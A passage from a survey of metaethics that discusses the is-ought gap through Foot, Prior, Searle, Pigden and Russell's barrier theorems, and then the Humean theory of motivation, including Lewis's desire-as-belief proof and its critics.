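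The same problem arises in a harder case. In 1960 black students in the American South sat down at lunch counters reserved for white customers. By local convention this showed a lack of respect, and it gave offence. If we say that the students were not rude because nobody was entitled to take offence, our premise contains a value judgment. Foot could say instead that they were rude by the etiquette of that time and place. That seems the better answer, but it states a fact about a code, and the students could accept that fact and still refuse to leave.

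Foot was more interested in evidence than in entailment. Stevenson had allowed any belief to count as a reason if it changed someone's attitude. Foot objected that we should accept a conclusion when the evidence for it is good, rather than take evidence like a medicine and wait to see whether it works. She thought that moral words also have rules of evidence, and that these rules concern harm, benefit and importance. If some people insisted that nobody should look at hedgehogs by moonlight, and saw no point in the rule, we would have no reason to call it a moral principle. Nietzsche said that he wanted to increase suffering, but he counts as a moralist because he connected suffering with strength and individuality.

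Foot's limit on what can count as a moral view is plausible, though it settles fewer disputes than she hoped. The woman who admires Hume's hermit appeals to self-mastery, a recognisable good, and her opponent appeals to health and happiness. Foot's rules allow both appeals but provide no way to weigh one against the other.

### Cruelty

Philosophers call words like "rude", "cruel", "brave" and "chaste" thick concepts because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. "Good" and "ought" are thin because they describe very little. Hare and other noncognitivists divided thick words into a description and an evaluation. "Cruel" might mean "causing suffering with indifference or pleasure", with condemnation added. The facts about an act would then entail the description but not the condemnation.

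According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot attacked this kind of division in "Moral Beliefs" (1959), where she denied that even "good" has a separate evaluative component. John McDowell argued in 1981 that we may be unable to find the descriptive part of a thick word. An outsider who doesn't know why people care about cruelty might try to learn the word from examples. A dentist who hurts a patient isn't cruel, but a guest who makes a true remark about his host's dead son may be. McDowell thought the outsider might see nothing the cruel acts have in common, and so be unable to tell how people would apply the word to a new case.

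In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam added that we use "cruel" to explain as well as to criticize. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is both explaining the rebellion and criticizing the king. Putnam concluded that description and evaluation are entangled in such words and that nobody can separate them.

Defenders of the division have several replies. Simon Blackburn pointed out that the things people find funny may have nothing in common except that they amuse us. An outsider with no sense of humour couldn't predict what we would laugh at, but this doesn't show that amusement is a way of perceiving facts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in 2009 that the descriptive part of a thick word can be incomplete. Calling an act cruel might mean that it is wrong because of certain features to do with causing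 suffering, without specifying those features. The outsider would then need moral judgment to fill them in, as McDowell said, but "wrong" would still be a separate part of the meaning.

Pekka Väyrynen argued in 2013 that the evaluation is usually not part of the word's meaning. Someone who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality will hesitate to say either that a dance is lewd or that it isn't. Väyrynen explains this by arguing that speakers normally convey disapproval when they use the word, but do not state it. This fits Foot's example of a man who will not discuss what is rude.

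The replies show only that the division is possible. But even if McDowell is right, he has not derived a value from facts. If an outsider has to appreciate our concern about cruelty before he can apply the word, he could not tell from the facts alone which acts are cruel. Inseparable thick concepts threaten the is-ought gap in another way. The gap presupposes that we can sort sentences into factual and evaluative ones, and "the king's cruelty provoked a rebellion" may not belong in either group.

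### Tea-drinking

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the gap in a 1949 book but later changed his mind. In *The autonomy of ethics*, Prior (1960) attacked it using only elementary logic. His best-known example raises the question of whether "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is a moral sentence.

Suppose that it is. Since any statement entails that either it or some other statement is true, we can argue:

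1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The premise is factual and the conclusion is moral, so this inference crosses the gap. Now suppose that the sentence is not moral. Then we can use it as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
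3. Therefore all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid. Neither premise is now moral, but the conclusion obviously is. So however we classify the sentence, some valid inference leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. The premise about tea in the second argument is false, but this does not matter because the is-ought gap is a claim about which conclusions follow from which premises.

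Prior had refuted the gap as philosophers usually stated it, but nobody could use his examples to find out what to do. J. M. Shorter replied in 1961 that they suffer from "a certain futility". Someone might accept that either tea-drinking is common or New Zealanders ought to be shot, but only because she believes that tea-drinking is common. She can never use this disjunction to conclude that New Zealanders ought to be shot, because she would first have to learn that tea-drinking is not common, and she would then lose her reason for accepting the disjunction.

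Toomas Karmo argued in 1988 that whether the disjunction is ethical depends on the facts. If tea-drinking is common, the disjunction is true whatever the correct moral standards are, so it is not ethical. If tea-drinking is not common, its truth depends entirely on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot, so it is ethical. The second argument has true premises only if tea-drinking is not common, and then one of its premises is ethical. Karmo concluded that some valid arguments cross the gap, but none with true premises do.

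### Promising

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a derivation that someone could actually use:

1. Jones told Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones made Smith a promise.
3. By promising, he took on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. He therefore has that obligation.
5. He ought to pay.

Searle used additional premises to get from each line to the next. To get from line 1 to line 2, he added the plain facts that Jones was conscious, spoke English, was not acting in a play, and so on. To reach line 3, he added that all promises are acts of placing oneself under an obligation, which he thought was true by definition. For lines 4 and 5, he needed to assume that other things are equal.

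Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, singled out the last two steps of Searle's derivation. Pigden explains that Jones may have already promised the same money to somebody else, or may need it to save a relative from starving. Saying that other things are equal means that no such consideration releases him from his promise, and this looks like a moral judgment. Searle replied that if nobody in fact has a reason to offer against paying, there is nothing to evaluate. He added that he could move the qualification into the conclusion, making it "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden accepts that this conclusion is still a moral one, since people have fought over conditional claims such as "If the sovereign gives you an order, you ought to obey it".

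Pigden, developing a point from a paper by Hare, makes a stronger criticism of the claim that promises create obligations by definition. If the claim is true by definition, nobody who understands the word "promise" can deny it. The radical philosopher William Godwin denied it in 1793. He argued that if what I have promised is just, I ought to do it because it is just, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it, however solemnly I promised. In his view, the promise itself adds no obligation. This view is eccentric, but Godwin plainly understood the word "promise".

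Pigden supports the point with the example of a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Catholicism under a show of Protestant zeal. When Winchilsea refused to apologise, Wellington challenged him. We can copy Searle's steps: Wellington uttered the words of a challenge, so he challenged Winchilsea, so he placed Winchilsea under an obligation to fight or apologise, so Winchilsea ought to have done one or the other. Hardly anyone now accepts this conclusion; we accept only that he ought to have done so *according to the code of duelling*. In the same way, Pigden argues, Searle has shown only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising.

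Searle replied to this kind of objection by saying that the notion of obligation involves consent, and that Winchilsea had not agreed to be challenged. Pigden answers that people have often thought themselves bound without consenting. Orestes believed he had to avenge his father, and Hume observed that subjects almost everywhere suppose they are born owing obedience to their prince.

The dispute is therefore over the step where "obligation" shifts from meaning what the rules of promising require to meaning what Jones really ought to do. If the word refers only to the rules throughout, lines 3 and 4 are acceptable, but line 5 doesn't follow from line 4. If it means a real moral obligation, line 5 follows easily from line 4, but Godwin will reject line 3. On either reading, Searle needs the extra moral premise that people ought to follow the rules of promising.

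Searle distinguished questions asked within the institution of promising from questions about the institution. He said that asking within it whether one ought to keep a promise is like asking whether triangles have three sides. That may be true, but Godwin was asking about the institution, so Searle's derivation doesn't answer him. Hume did have an answer, since he thought we approve of people who keep their promises and he defined virtue by what spectators approve of. Pigden points out that if this definition were correct, facts about human feeling would supply the missing premise.

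### New words in a conclusion

Foot and Searle relied on the meanings of "rude" and "promise". If the gap is only a claim about what follows by logical form, then only Prior's examples count against it. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) tried to defend the gap by explaining what is wrong with inferences like Prior's.

From "tea-drinking is common in England" it also follows that "tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The inference is valid, but we learn nothing about hedgehogs from it, because it would stay valid if we replaced "are hedgehogs" with any other phrase. Pigden says that such a phrase occurs vacuously. His theorem is that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but in none of its premises, it occurs vacuously.

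To prove this, suppose that a valid argument contains "hedgehog" only in its conclusion, and that replacing the word with "teapot" would make the argument invalid. Then in some possible case the premises are true and the conclusion about teapots is false. Now reinterpret "hedgehog" so that it applies to exactly the teapots in that case. The premises are still true, since they do not contain the word, but the original conclusion is false. So the original argument is invalid, which contradicts the assumption.

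If "ought" is an ordinary non-logical word, the theorem applies to it. In Prior's first argument "ought to be shot" is vacuous: we could replace it with "ought to be given medals" and the argument would still be valid. In his second argument the phrase is not vacuous, but it already occurs in a premise. Pigden can therefore say that no one can validly derive a non-vacuous "ought" from premises that lack one.

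Many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word with its own laws, which they study in deontic logic. One of the usual laws is that whatever ought to be the case is possible. Pigden rejects deontic logic altogether because he thinks its laws are controversial moral or metaphysical claims. He gives the example of Martin Luther, who held that God's foreknowledge makes all our acts necessary, but that many of them ought not to happen. Luther may have been wrong, but it is hard to believe that he contradicted himself.

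The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz avoided this quarrel in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). He treated "ought" as an operator that applies to whole sentences, like "necessarily". He then considered a large class of deontic logics that lack certain bridge principles, which link what ought to be the case with what is the case. He proved that in these logics, if "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace the predicates that follow it with any others and the argument stays valid. In Pigden's example, if some factual premises yielded a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they would equally yield the same conclusion with "we ought to smite the godly", so the conclusion could not guide anyone.

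Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) used a different method in *Is, Ought, and Cut*. By examining the structure of proofs, they showed that in a range of deontic logics, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises. This result rules out Prior's second conclusion but doesn't cover his first, the disjunction, because it is only partly normative.

### From "some" to "all"

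Prior's trick also works outside ethics. Nobody thinks we can deduce a general statement from particular ones. Yet "Moore belonged to a secret society" entails "Moore belonged to a secret society, or all the Cambridge spies did", and we can raise the same dilemma about whether this disjunction is general. Philosophers still distinguish "some" from "all" despite such examples. In *Barriers to Implication* (2010), Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proposed treating the is-ought gap as one of several such barriers to deduction and finding a single explanation for them.

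In a review of Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) illustrates the explanation with the Cambridge spies. Logicians describe a possible situation with a model, which specifies what things there are and what is true of them. Suppose a model contains just two spies, Burgess and Maclean, who both fled to Russia. In this model, it is true that Burgess and Maclean fled and that all the spies fled. If we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in England, the particular statement about Burgess and Maclean remains true, but the general statement about all the spies becomes false. The general statement therefore doesn't follow from the particular one.

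Changing what ought to be the case works in a similar way. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, uses models with four parts:

- *W*, a set of possible worlds
- @, the one that is actual
- *I*, which says which basic sentences are true in which worlds
- *S*, a non-empty set of worlds chosen from *W*, in which everything is as it ought to be

"Jones ought to pay" is true in a model if Jones pays in every world in *S*. A norm-shift changes *S* and leaves the other three parts as they were. A sentence, or a set of sentences, is normative if it is true in some model and a norm-shift of that model makes it false. Otherwise it is descriptive. Russell's theorem then says:

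*If the set of premises Γ is descriptive and the conclusion φ is normative, Γ does not entail φ, unless φ is true in every norm-shift of every model of Γ.*

A model of Γ is one in which all the premises in Γ are true. To prove the theorem, suppose that the exception does not apply. Then some model of Γ has a norm-shift in which the conclusion φ is false. The premises are still true there, because they are descriptive, so Γ does not entail φ.

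Let *p* be "tea-drinking is common in England" and O*q* be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". The disjunction "*p* or O*q*" is normative because, if *p* is false and O*q* is true, we can make it false by choosing ideal worlds in which New Zealanders are unharmed. Prior's first argument, from *p* to "*p* or O*q*", falls under the exception because no norm-shift makes *p* false, and *p* makes the disjunction true. His second argument has the premises "not *p*" and "*p* or O*q*". A norm-shift can make one of these premises false, so the set is already normative.

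In the 2010 version, Restall and Russell counted a sentence as normative only if *every* model in which it was true had a norm-shift in which it was false. Prior's disjunction fails this test because it stays true under every norm-shift wherever tea-drinking is common. But it isn't descriptive either, so the theorem didn't cover it. This omission was serious because the disjunction is equivalent to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is just the sort of moral premise a person would need to infer from a fact about tea-drinking that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, also objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

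Russell's exception allows inferences of this kind. George Mavrodes gave a more natural example in 1964, the inference from "Jones cannot pay" to "it is not the case that Jones ought to pay." If Jones pays in no possible world, he pays in no ideal world, whichever worlds we choose as ideal.

For descriptive premises, the exception applies in exactly the cases where the premises entail the conclusion, because every model counts as a norm-shift of itself. The theorem therefore cannot be used to tell valid inferences from invalid ones. It does show that facts entail a normative sentence only if, given those facts, the sentence is true whatever the norms are. This condition still rules out many inferences. Suppose the facts are consistent with a model in which Jones pays in some possible worlds and not in others. Then we can choose ideal worlds of either kind, so the facts entail neither that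 he ought to pay nor that it is false that he ought to.

Searle could accept all this. Russell has the advantage over Schurz of not needing a list of moral words, but she does have to decide how to represent ordinary sentences in her models. If we treat "Jones promised" as a basic sentence, norm-shifts cannot affect it. It is then descriptive because we chose to represent it that way. Searle would object that a model misrepresents what "promise" means if Jones promised and other things are equal, but he pays in no ideal world. The theorem does not show that Searle is wrong, and Godwin's example is a better argument against him.

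### Definition, necessity and evidence

Facts can support a conclusion without logically entailing it. Three other relations are easy to confuse with logical entailment, and the theorems do not rule out any of them.

| Relation | An ordinary example | When it would connect facts to values |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by meaning | Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife | If moral words had definitions in factual terms |
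| Necessity | This is water, so it is H2O | If two acts could not differ in value without some other difference |
| Evidence | There are wet footprints in the hall, so someone has come in | If facts could make a value judgment more likely to be true |

Many arguments that the gap can be crossed belong in the first row, including Searle's and the one Marshall finds in Kant. A defender of the gap needs something like Moore's open question argument to block them.

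The second row describes supervenience, which most philosophers accept in some form. Pigden explains why it does not threaten the gap. Perhaps any act with all the natural features of a particular act of torture must be wrong. But "if an act has those features, it is wrong" would still not be a truth of logic. Someone could deny it without contradicting himself, just as someone could deny that water is H2O without contradicting himself.

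Russell's book also proves a barrier between the past and the future, so no description of past sunrises entails that the sun will rise tomorrow. We still think past sunrises are excellent evidence that it will. Foot may likewise be right that the harm an act does is evidence that it is wrong, even though Russell is right about entailment. A sceptic can ask what justifies inferring wrongness from harm, but he can ask the same about inferring the future from the past, so a noncognitivist has to show that the inference to wrongness is worse.

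### Emotivism after the proofs

Russell's work strengthens Pigden's case that the gap gives no support to noncognitivism, because she proves all her barriers in the same way. One of them separates sentences containing words like "I" and "here" from those without them. Even if I know that the police will arrest the suspect, I can't deduce that they will arrest me unless I also know that I am the suspect. Nobody concludes from this that "I am the suspect" expresses a feeling, and philosophers don't usually conclude from the other barriers that statements about all spies are neither true nor false.

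Pigden once thought that Schurz's theorem might support noncognitivism, but he later changed his mind. The theorem applies to "Smith believes that" as well as to "it ought to be the case that". The fact that the earth is round implies nothing about whether Smith believes it, but whether he believes it is still a matter of fact.

Pigden blames the verification principle for the fact that so many philosophers thought the gap important for emotivism. Many positivists thought that a statement about a hedgehog followed, more or less, from statements about what people would see and feel in its presence. If so, only ethical statements seemed not to follow from the evidence. That would have needed a special explanation, which emotivism provided. Once philosophers gave up the verification principle, they had to admit that statements about physical objects don't follow from statements about experience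 either. Pigden thinks that Foot's opponents were wrong to infer from the gap that morality is not factual, and that Foot made the same mistake when she denied the gap to avoid that conclusion.

Russell's models closely resemble the pairs of worlds and norms that Gibbard used to explain the logic of moral sentences, and like those pairs, they suit both realists and expressivists. Russell's theorem is true whether reason discovers the one correct choice of ideal worlds, as Clarke could say, or choosing the ideal worlds is planning how to live, as Gibbard could say.

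## Whether a belief can be a desire, since 1957

Suppose there are moral facts, and Hägerström's emotionless visitor from another planet learns them and correctly believes that feeding the hungry is good. The visitor may still not care whether anyone feeds them. Hume thought reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and the modern Humean theory of motivation holds that every action needs a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it. If this theory is right, a being with only beliefs could know everything about what is good without wanting any of it.

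The theory also matters to the argument for emotivism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith discusses three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Anyone who makes a moral judgment thereby has some motive to act on it.
- A belief gives nobody a motive without a desire, and anyone could have the belief without the desire.

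Emotivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs, and critics of internalism deny that such judgments always motivate. Thomas Nagel and John McDowell thought that moral judgments are beliefs and do motivate, so they rejected the Humean claim that belief alone cannot motivate.

### The shopper and the detective

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" but he has bought margarine. It would be absurd for him to fix the mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. He should go back and change what he bought. If the detective's list says "butter", however, the detective should correct the list.

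Anscombe was explaining how people know what they are intentionally doing. Later philosophers applied her example to belief and desire, and called the difference between them "direction of fit." Beliefs are like the detective's list, because we should change them to match the world. Desires are like the shopper's list, because we aim to change the world to match them.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this difference to argue that every motive needs a desire:

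1. Anyone who has a motive for doing something has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. A state that the world is supposed to fit is a desire.
4. Therefore anyone who has a motive has a desire.

"Desire" has a broad sense here. It covers a weary determination to do one's duty as well as a craving for chocolate.

Smith still had to explain what "supposed to" means. Law (2007) points out in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith could not explain it in normative terms, because he wanted to use the theory later in an account of normative judgment. Smith therefore relied on how beliefs and desires tend to behave. If a man believes that there is milk in the fridge and sees that there is none, he tends to lose the belief. If he wants there to be milk and sees that there is none, he tends to keep the desire and go to the shop.

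Law doubts that all beliefs and desires behave like this. Someone on a high, solid balcony may keep believing that she will fall. People can also lose a desire when they see that nothing will satisfy it. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better, and suggested that the women had adjusted to having less health care available. Smith can reply that a tendency need not always show itself, just as sugar is still soluble when it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with it.

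Law's better example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A teacher who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal, but has no tendency to stop believing that they are equal. This is a good objection to Smith's wording, but a small change would meet it. The teacher would change her mind if she measured the lines again and got different results, so her belief does respond to evidence, though not to every appearance.

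A single state might still have both directions of fit. Smith calls this idea "just plain incoherent", because the sight of the empty fridge would have to make the state both disappear and persist. Law disagrees. If someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage to believe it, you ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because it pays. Law is right that these two "oughts" don't contradict each other, since they belong to different standards. But your belief is still not a desire, because it doesn't incline you to get pixies to march along the wall.

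Margaret Little's proposal, which Law mentions but does not rely on, is more promising. She suggests that one state can have two contents, each with its own direction of fit. A woman's conviction about visiting her father might include both the belief that a visit would be good and the desire to visit. Noticing that she has not visited him gives her no evidence against the belief, so she can keep both the belief and the desire.

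If Little is right, Smith's argument shows that every motive involves a desire, but not that the desire is always separate from a belief. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not identified the central issue between the two sides, and that Smith's arguments would not settle it.

### Nagel on prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel accepted that people who act intentionally have a desire to do what they do. He denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. We arrive at others by deliberating, and Nagel called these motivated desires.

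Suppose a dentist tells a woman that her tooth will ache next month unless he fills it now. She feels no pain but makes an appointment. She wants to avoid the pain, but on Nagel's view this is true simply because her belief about next month has moved her. The belief can move her because she thinks of herself as someone who will still exist next month, and of next month as no less real than today.

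A Humean will answer that she already had a general desire for her own future comfort, and that the dentist's news only directed it. Nagel objects that a man without that desire would then have no reason to see the dentist, even though he knows that he will be in agony and will wish he had gone. That conclusion does sound wrong, but if the man knows about the pain and stays at home, his belief has not moved him, even if he has a reason to go. Nagel can call him irrational, and a Humean can say that he lacks a desire most people have.

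Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong Humean theory against views like Nagel's. He holds that an action requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. He tries to answer the objection that Humeans can invent an earlier desire whenever they need one by arguing that desire does more than cause action. When we want something, the thought of getting it also pleases us, and our attention keeps returning to it. If the woman had always felt relieved at the thought of a painless future, that would be some evidence that she had the desire before the dentist spoke.

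### McDowell on the virtuous person

Smith (1989) names McDowell as a philosopher who thinks that cognitive states alone can move people to act. McDowell developed this view in the late 1970s by considering what a virtuous person perceives.

Two men are about to leave for a party when a friend telephones in distress. Both understand that she is unhappy and would like company. One goes to see her, and the other goes to the party. A Humean would say that they have the same beliefs and different desires. McDowell would say that the kind man sees the situation differently. He sees his friend's distress as a reason to go to her, so clearly that the party no longer counts as a reason not to. On this view, his perception explains why he goes. We can also say that he wanted to help her, but this adds nothing to the explanation.

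A third man poses a difficulty for McDowell. He agrees that his friend needs him and that he ought to go to him, but he has to struggle against his wish to go to the party. McDowell thinks this man's desires have clouded his view of the situation. That may be true, but McDowell needs some way to tell that the view is clouded besides noticing how strongly the party attracts him. Otherwise, seeing the situation clearly just includes having the right motive, and a Humean can treat seeing clearly as a belief combined with a desire. McDowell would deny that we can separate the belief from the desire, much as he denied that we can separate the description in "cruel" from the evaluation.

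### Depression

As McDowell describes it, the kind man's perception seems to be both a belief and a desire. Some philosophers call such a state a "besire", and *Towards a Procedural Deontology* uses the term for a state with elements of both.

Suppose a woman has volunteered at a hospice for years because she thinks it is good to comfort the dying, and then becomes depressed. She still says the work is good, gives the same reasons and argues with anyone who denies it, but she no longer has any desire to go. If her conviction had been a single state that was both a belief and a desire, she could not have lost the desire and kept the belief.

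A defender of besires can reply that a depressed person no longer sees the work as she used to, and that what remains is a weaker belief. This reply fits depressed people who come to think that nothing is worth doing, but not those who insist that their work matters and find it painful that they no longer care.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, gave a different reply in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He thinks a belief can move a person without the help of a desire on some occasions and fail to move her on others. The volunteer's belief was enough when she was well, but depression now prevents it from having its usual effect. Dancy gives up besires and the claim that a moral judgment always moves the person who makes it, but he keeps Nagel's view that a belief can produce a motive.

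The Humean theory is right if the volunteer has lost a desire to help people, and Dancy is right if nothing is missing and depression merely interferes with the effect of her belief. We can't tell which from the example, or from a real person like her, though psychologists have looked for similar cases among brain-damaged patients and psychopaths.

On Dancy's view, the visitor from another planet might start feeding the hungry as soon as it learned that this was good, but on the Humean theory it would do nothing until it acquired a desire.

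### Lewis's theorem

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to refute one form of the anti-Humean view with mathematics. *Desire as belief* (1988) opens with a choice between two candidates for a job in a philosophy department. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be good. Lewis's opponent says your belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward with pleasure to having Neiss as a colleague, and your wish to hire the best candidate is also a desire, even though it gives you no such feeling.

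This answer shows only that a Humean can describe the case in her own terms, so Lewis looked for a stronger argument. He considered the thesis that a rational person wants a thing exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good. Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and Å (Lewis reads it "A-halo") the proposition that his getting it would be good. *P* measures how probable the person thinks a proposition is, and *V* how much she wants it to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is then:

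*V*(*A*) = *P*(Å)

If she is 70 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good, she must want it to degree 0.7. Since the thesis is about rationality in general, the two degrees must stay equal whenever she learns something and revises her beliefs.

Lewis's original proof used complicated algebra. He gave a simpler one in a sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996):

1. At the start, *V*(*A*) = *P*(Å).
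2. Suppose she learns that *A* is true. By the standard rule for revising beliefs, her new probability for Å is *P*(Å | *A*), the probability she previously gave to Å on the assumption that *A* is true. If the thesis still holds, this is also her new value for *A*.
3. Learning that *A* is true does not change how much she values *A*.
4. Therefore *P*(Å) = *P*(Å | *A*).

In the last line, Å is independent of *A*, so news that Meane has got the job must not make her any more or less confident that hiring him would be good. Her beliefs may meet this condition today, but the thesis has to hold after every change of belief, so the independence does too.

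It does not. Suppose that she thinks the four combinations of *A* and Å equally likely. A colleague who knows the truth about both then tells her that at least one of them is true. She rules out the case in which both are false, and the other three remain equally likely:

| Possibility | Probability at first | Probability after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
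| Meane gets the job, and this would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but his getting it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and his getting it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, *P*(Å) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. *P*(Å | *A*), the probability of Å given that Meane gets the job, is also 1/2, since the two possibilities in which he gets it are equally likely. After the news, *P*(Å) rises to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, but *P*(Å | *A*) is still 1/2, because those two possibilities are still equally likely. Å is no longer independent of *A*, so the thesis no longer holds.

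Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the two sides of the equation can come to differ greatly, so the proof also works against the weaker claim that they are nearly equal or proportional. The proof does not affect Nagel's claim that a belief can produce a desire, because Nagel proposed no formula for the desire's strength.

### Ways around the theorem

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, suggests that the strength of a desire should match *P*(Å | *A*) rather than the unconditional probability of Å. This makes sense because the fact that something happens can be evidence of whether it is good. A man may think that a promotion would probably be good for him, but also that his firm would promote him only if it were close to collapse. To decide how much to want the promotion, he should suppose that he gets it and ask how good that would be. In Lewis's example,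 *P*(Å | *A*) is 1/2 both before and after the colleague's news, so the difficulty does not arise.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives up the idea that a desire has to match the degree of belief in any single proposition. He holds that a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *g* × *P*(the world is good to degree *g* | *A*)

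Suppose that if Meane gets the job, there is a 60 per cent chance of a flourishing department, which is good to degree 10, and a 40 per cent chance of a quarrelsome one, which is good to degree 5. Hiring him then has a value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 5) = 8.

Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson show why degrees of goodness are necessary with an example in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat and may drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so on Lewis's version of the thesis the value of saving her is close to 1. Saving both should be about twice as desirable, but no probability can be greater than 1. This version therefore fails even without Lewis's proof, whereas Broome's formula can give saving both a much higher value.

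Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula. They can accept it and still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, which makes the formula plausible but means that it doesn't settle their dispute. Lewis considered a similar thesis in his sequel and thought it the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, later proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

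Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reject the assumption that Å is the same proposition whatever the person believes and wants. If "hiring Meane would be good" means "I approve of hiring Meane", it expresses different propositions for different speakers, and it can express a new one when the same speaker's attitudes change. After the colleague's news, the probability of the old Å may no longer match her desire, but the probability of the new one can. Lewis had noticed this response and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". Hájek and Pettit reply that the victory counts even if it is easy.

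If "good" means "I approve", two people who argue about Meane no longer contradict each other, which was Moore's objection to subjectivism. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. But a Humean could also accept that we want what we approve of. The visitor could not acquire a desire by learning such a fact, because the fact would be that it already approved of something.

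Their version for the word "right" avoids this problem. On one theory, the right treatment is the one with the best expected results according to the doctor's own probabilities. A blood test that changes those probabilities can also change what "the right treatment" means in her case, although her desires do not determine how good the results are.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the third step of the proof. In the decision theory that Lewis used, a proposition's value measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will won't excite you. Once you are completely certain, the news is worth no more than no news. So learning that *A* is true generally does change the value of *A*. Campbell (2017) also contends, in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, that the argument is unsound, because one of its essential assumptions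 is false by Lewis's own principles.

Lewis had defended the third step by considering completely detailed possibilities, which include the truth about what is good. If pain were the only good, he said, it would be good for us all to be in everlasting agony, whatever we actually think of pain. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a statement of its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean need not believe in such propositions. They point to work by Bradley and Christian List, who pair factual worlds with evaluative ones, much as Gibbard paired worlds with norms. In that framework we can ask how good it would be to hire Meane without also asking how good it would be if hiring him were good.

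An anti-Humean may still be uneasy, because survival does not become less good when we are sure of it. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, and that a person can still rank the possible worlds in the same order. The defence is reasonable, but it leaves *V* a poor measure of what people ordinarily mean by "good".

### Believing, wanting and having a reason

Much of this dispute becomes clearer if we separate believing that something is good, wanting it, and having a reason to want it, which usually occur together. The depressed volunteer believes that her work is good but does not want to do it. A smoker may want a cigarette without believing that it would be good to have one. A man asleep in a burning house has a reason to want to leave, though he neither believes that leaving would be good nor wants to leave.

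Smith distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain what a person does, from normative reasons, which justify it. The sleeping man has a normative reason to leave but no motivating one. The argument from direction of fit concerns only motivating reasons. Even if every motive needs a desire, people may have normative reasons to do things they don't already want to do. Nagel's imprudent man may therefore have a good reason to see the dentist even if his beliefs alone will never motivate him to go.

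Humeans can also accept that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that to believe you have a normative reason to do something is, roughly, to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Such a belief can be true or false. But someone who holds it without the matching desire is failing by her own standards, so reasoning can lead her to acquire the desire. On this account, the volunteer's belief and the desire she lacks are separate states, as Humeans think, and her depression has made her less than fully rational.

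For such beliefs to be about the same reasons for everyone, fully rational people would have to agree in what they want. Carnap thought that two perfect reasoners could differ in their values, and Smith needed to show that they would not. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book wrongly explained how we can criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake, and he now looks for a better explanation in what it is to be an agent. If the standard for criticising desires comes from agency, it may not apply to a being with only beliefs, since on the Humean theory such a being could not act and so would not be an agent.

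## Experiments on emotion and moral judgment, since 1994

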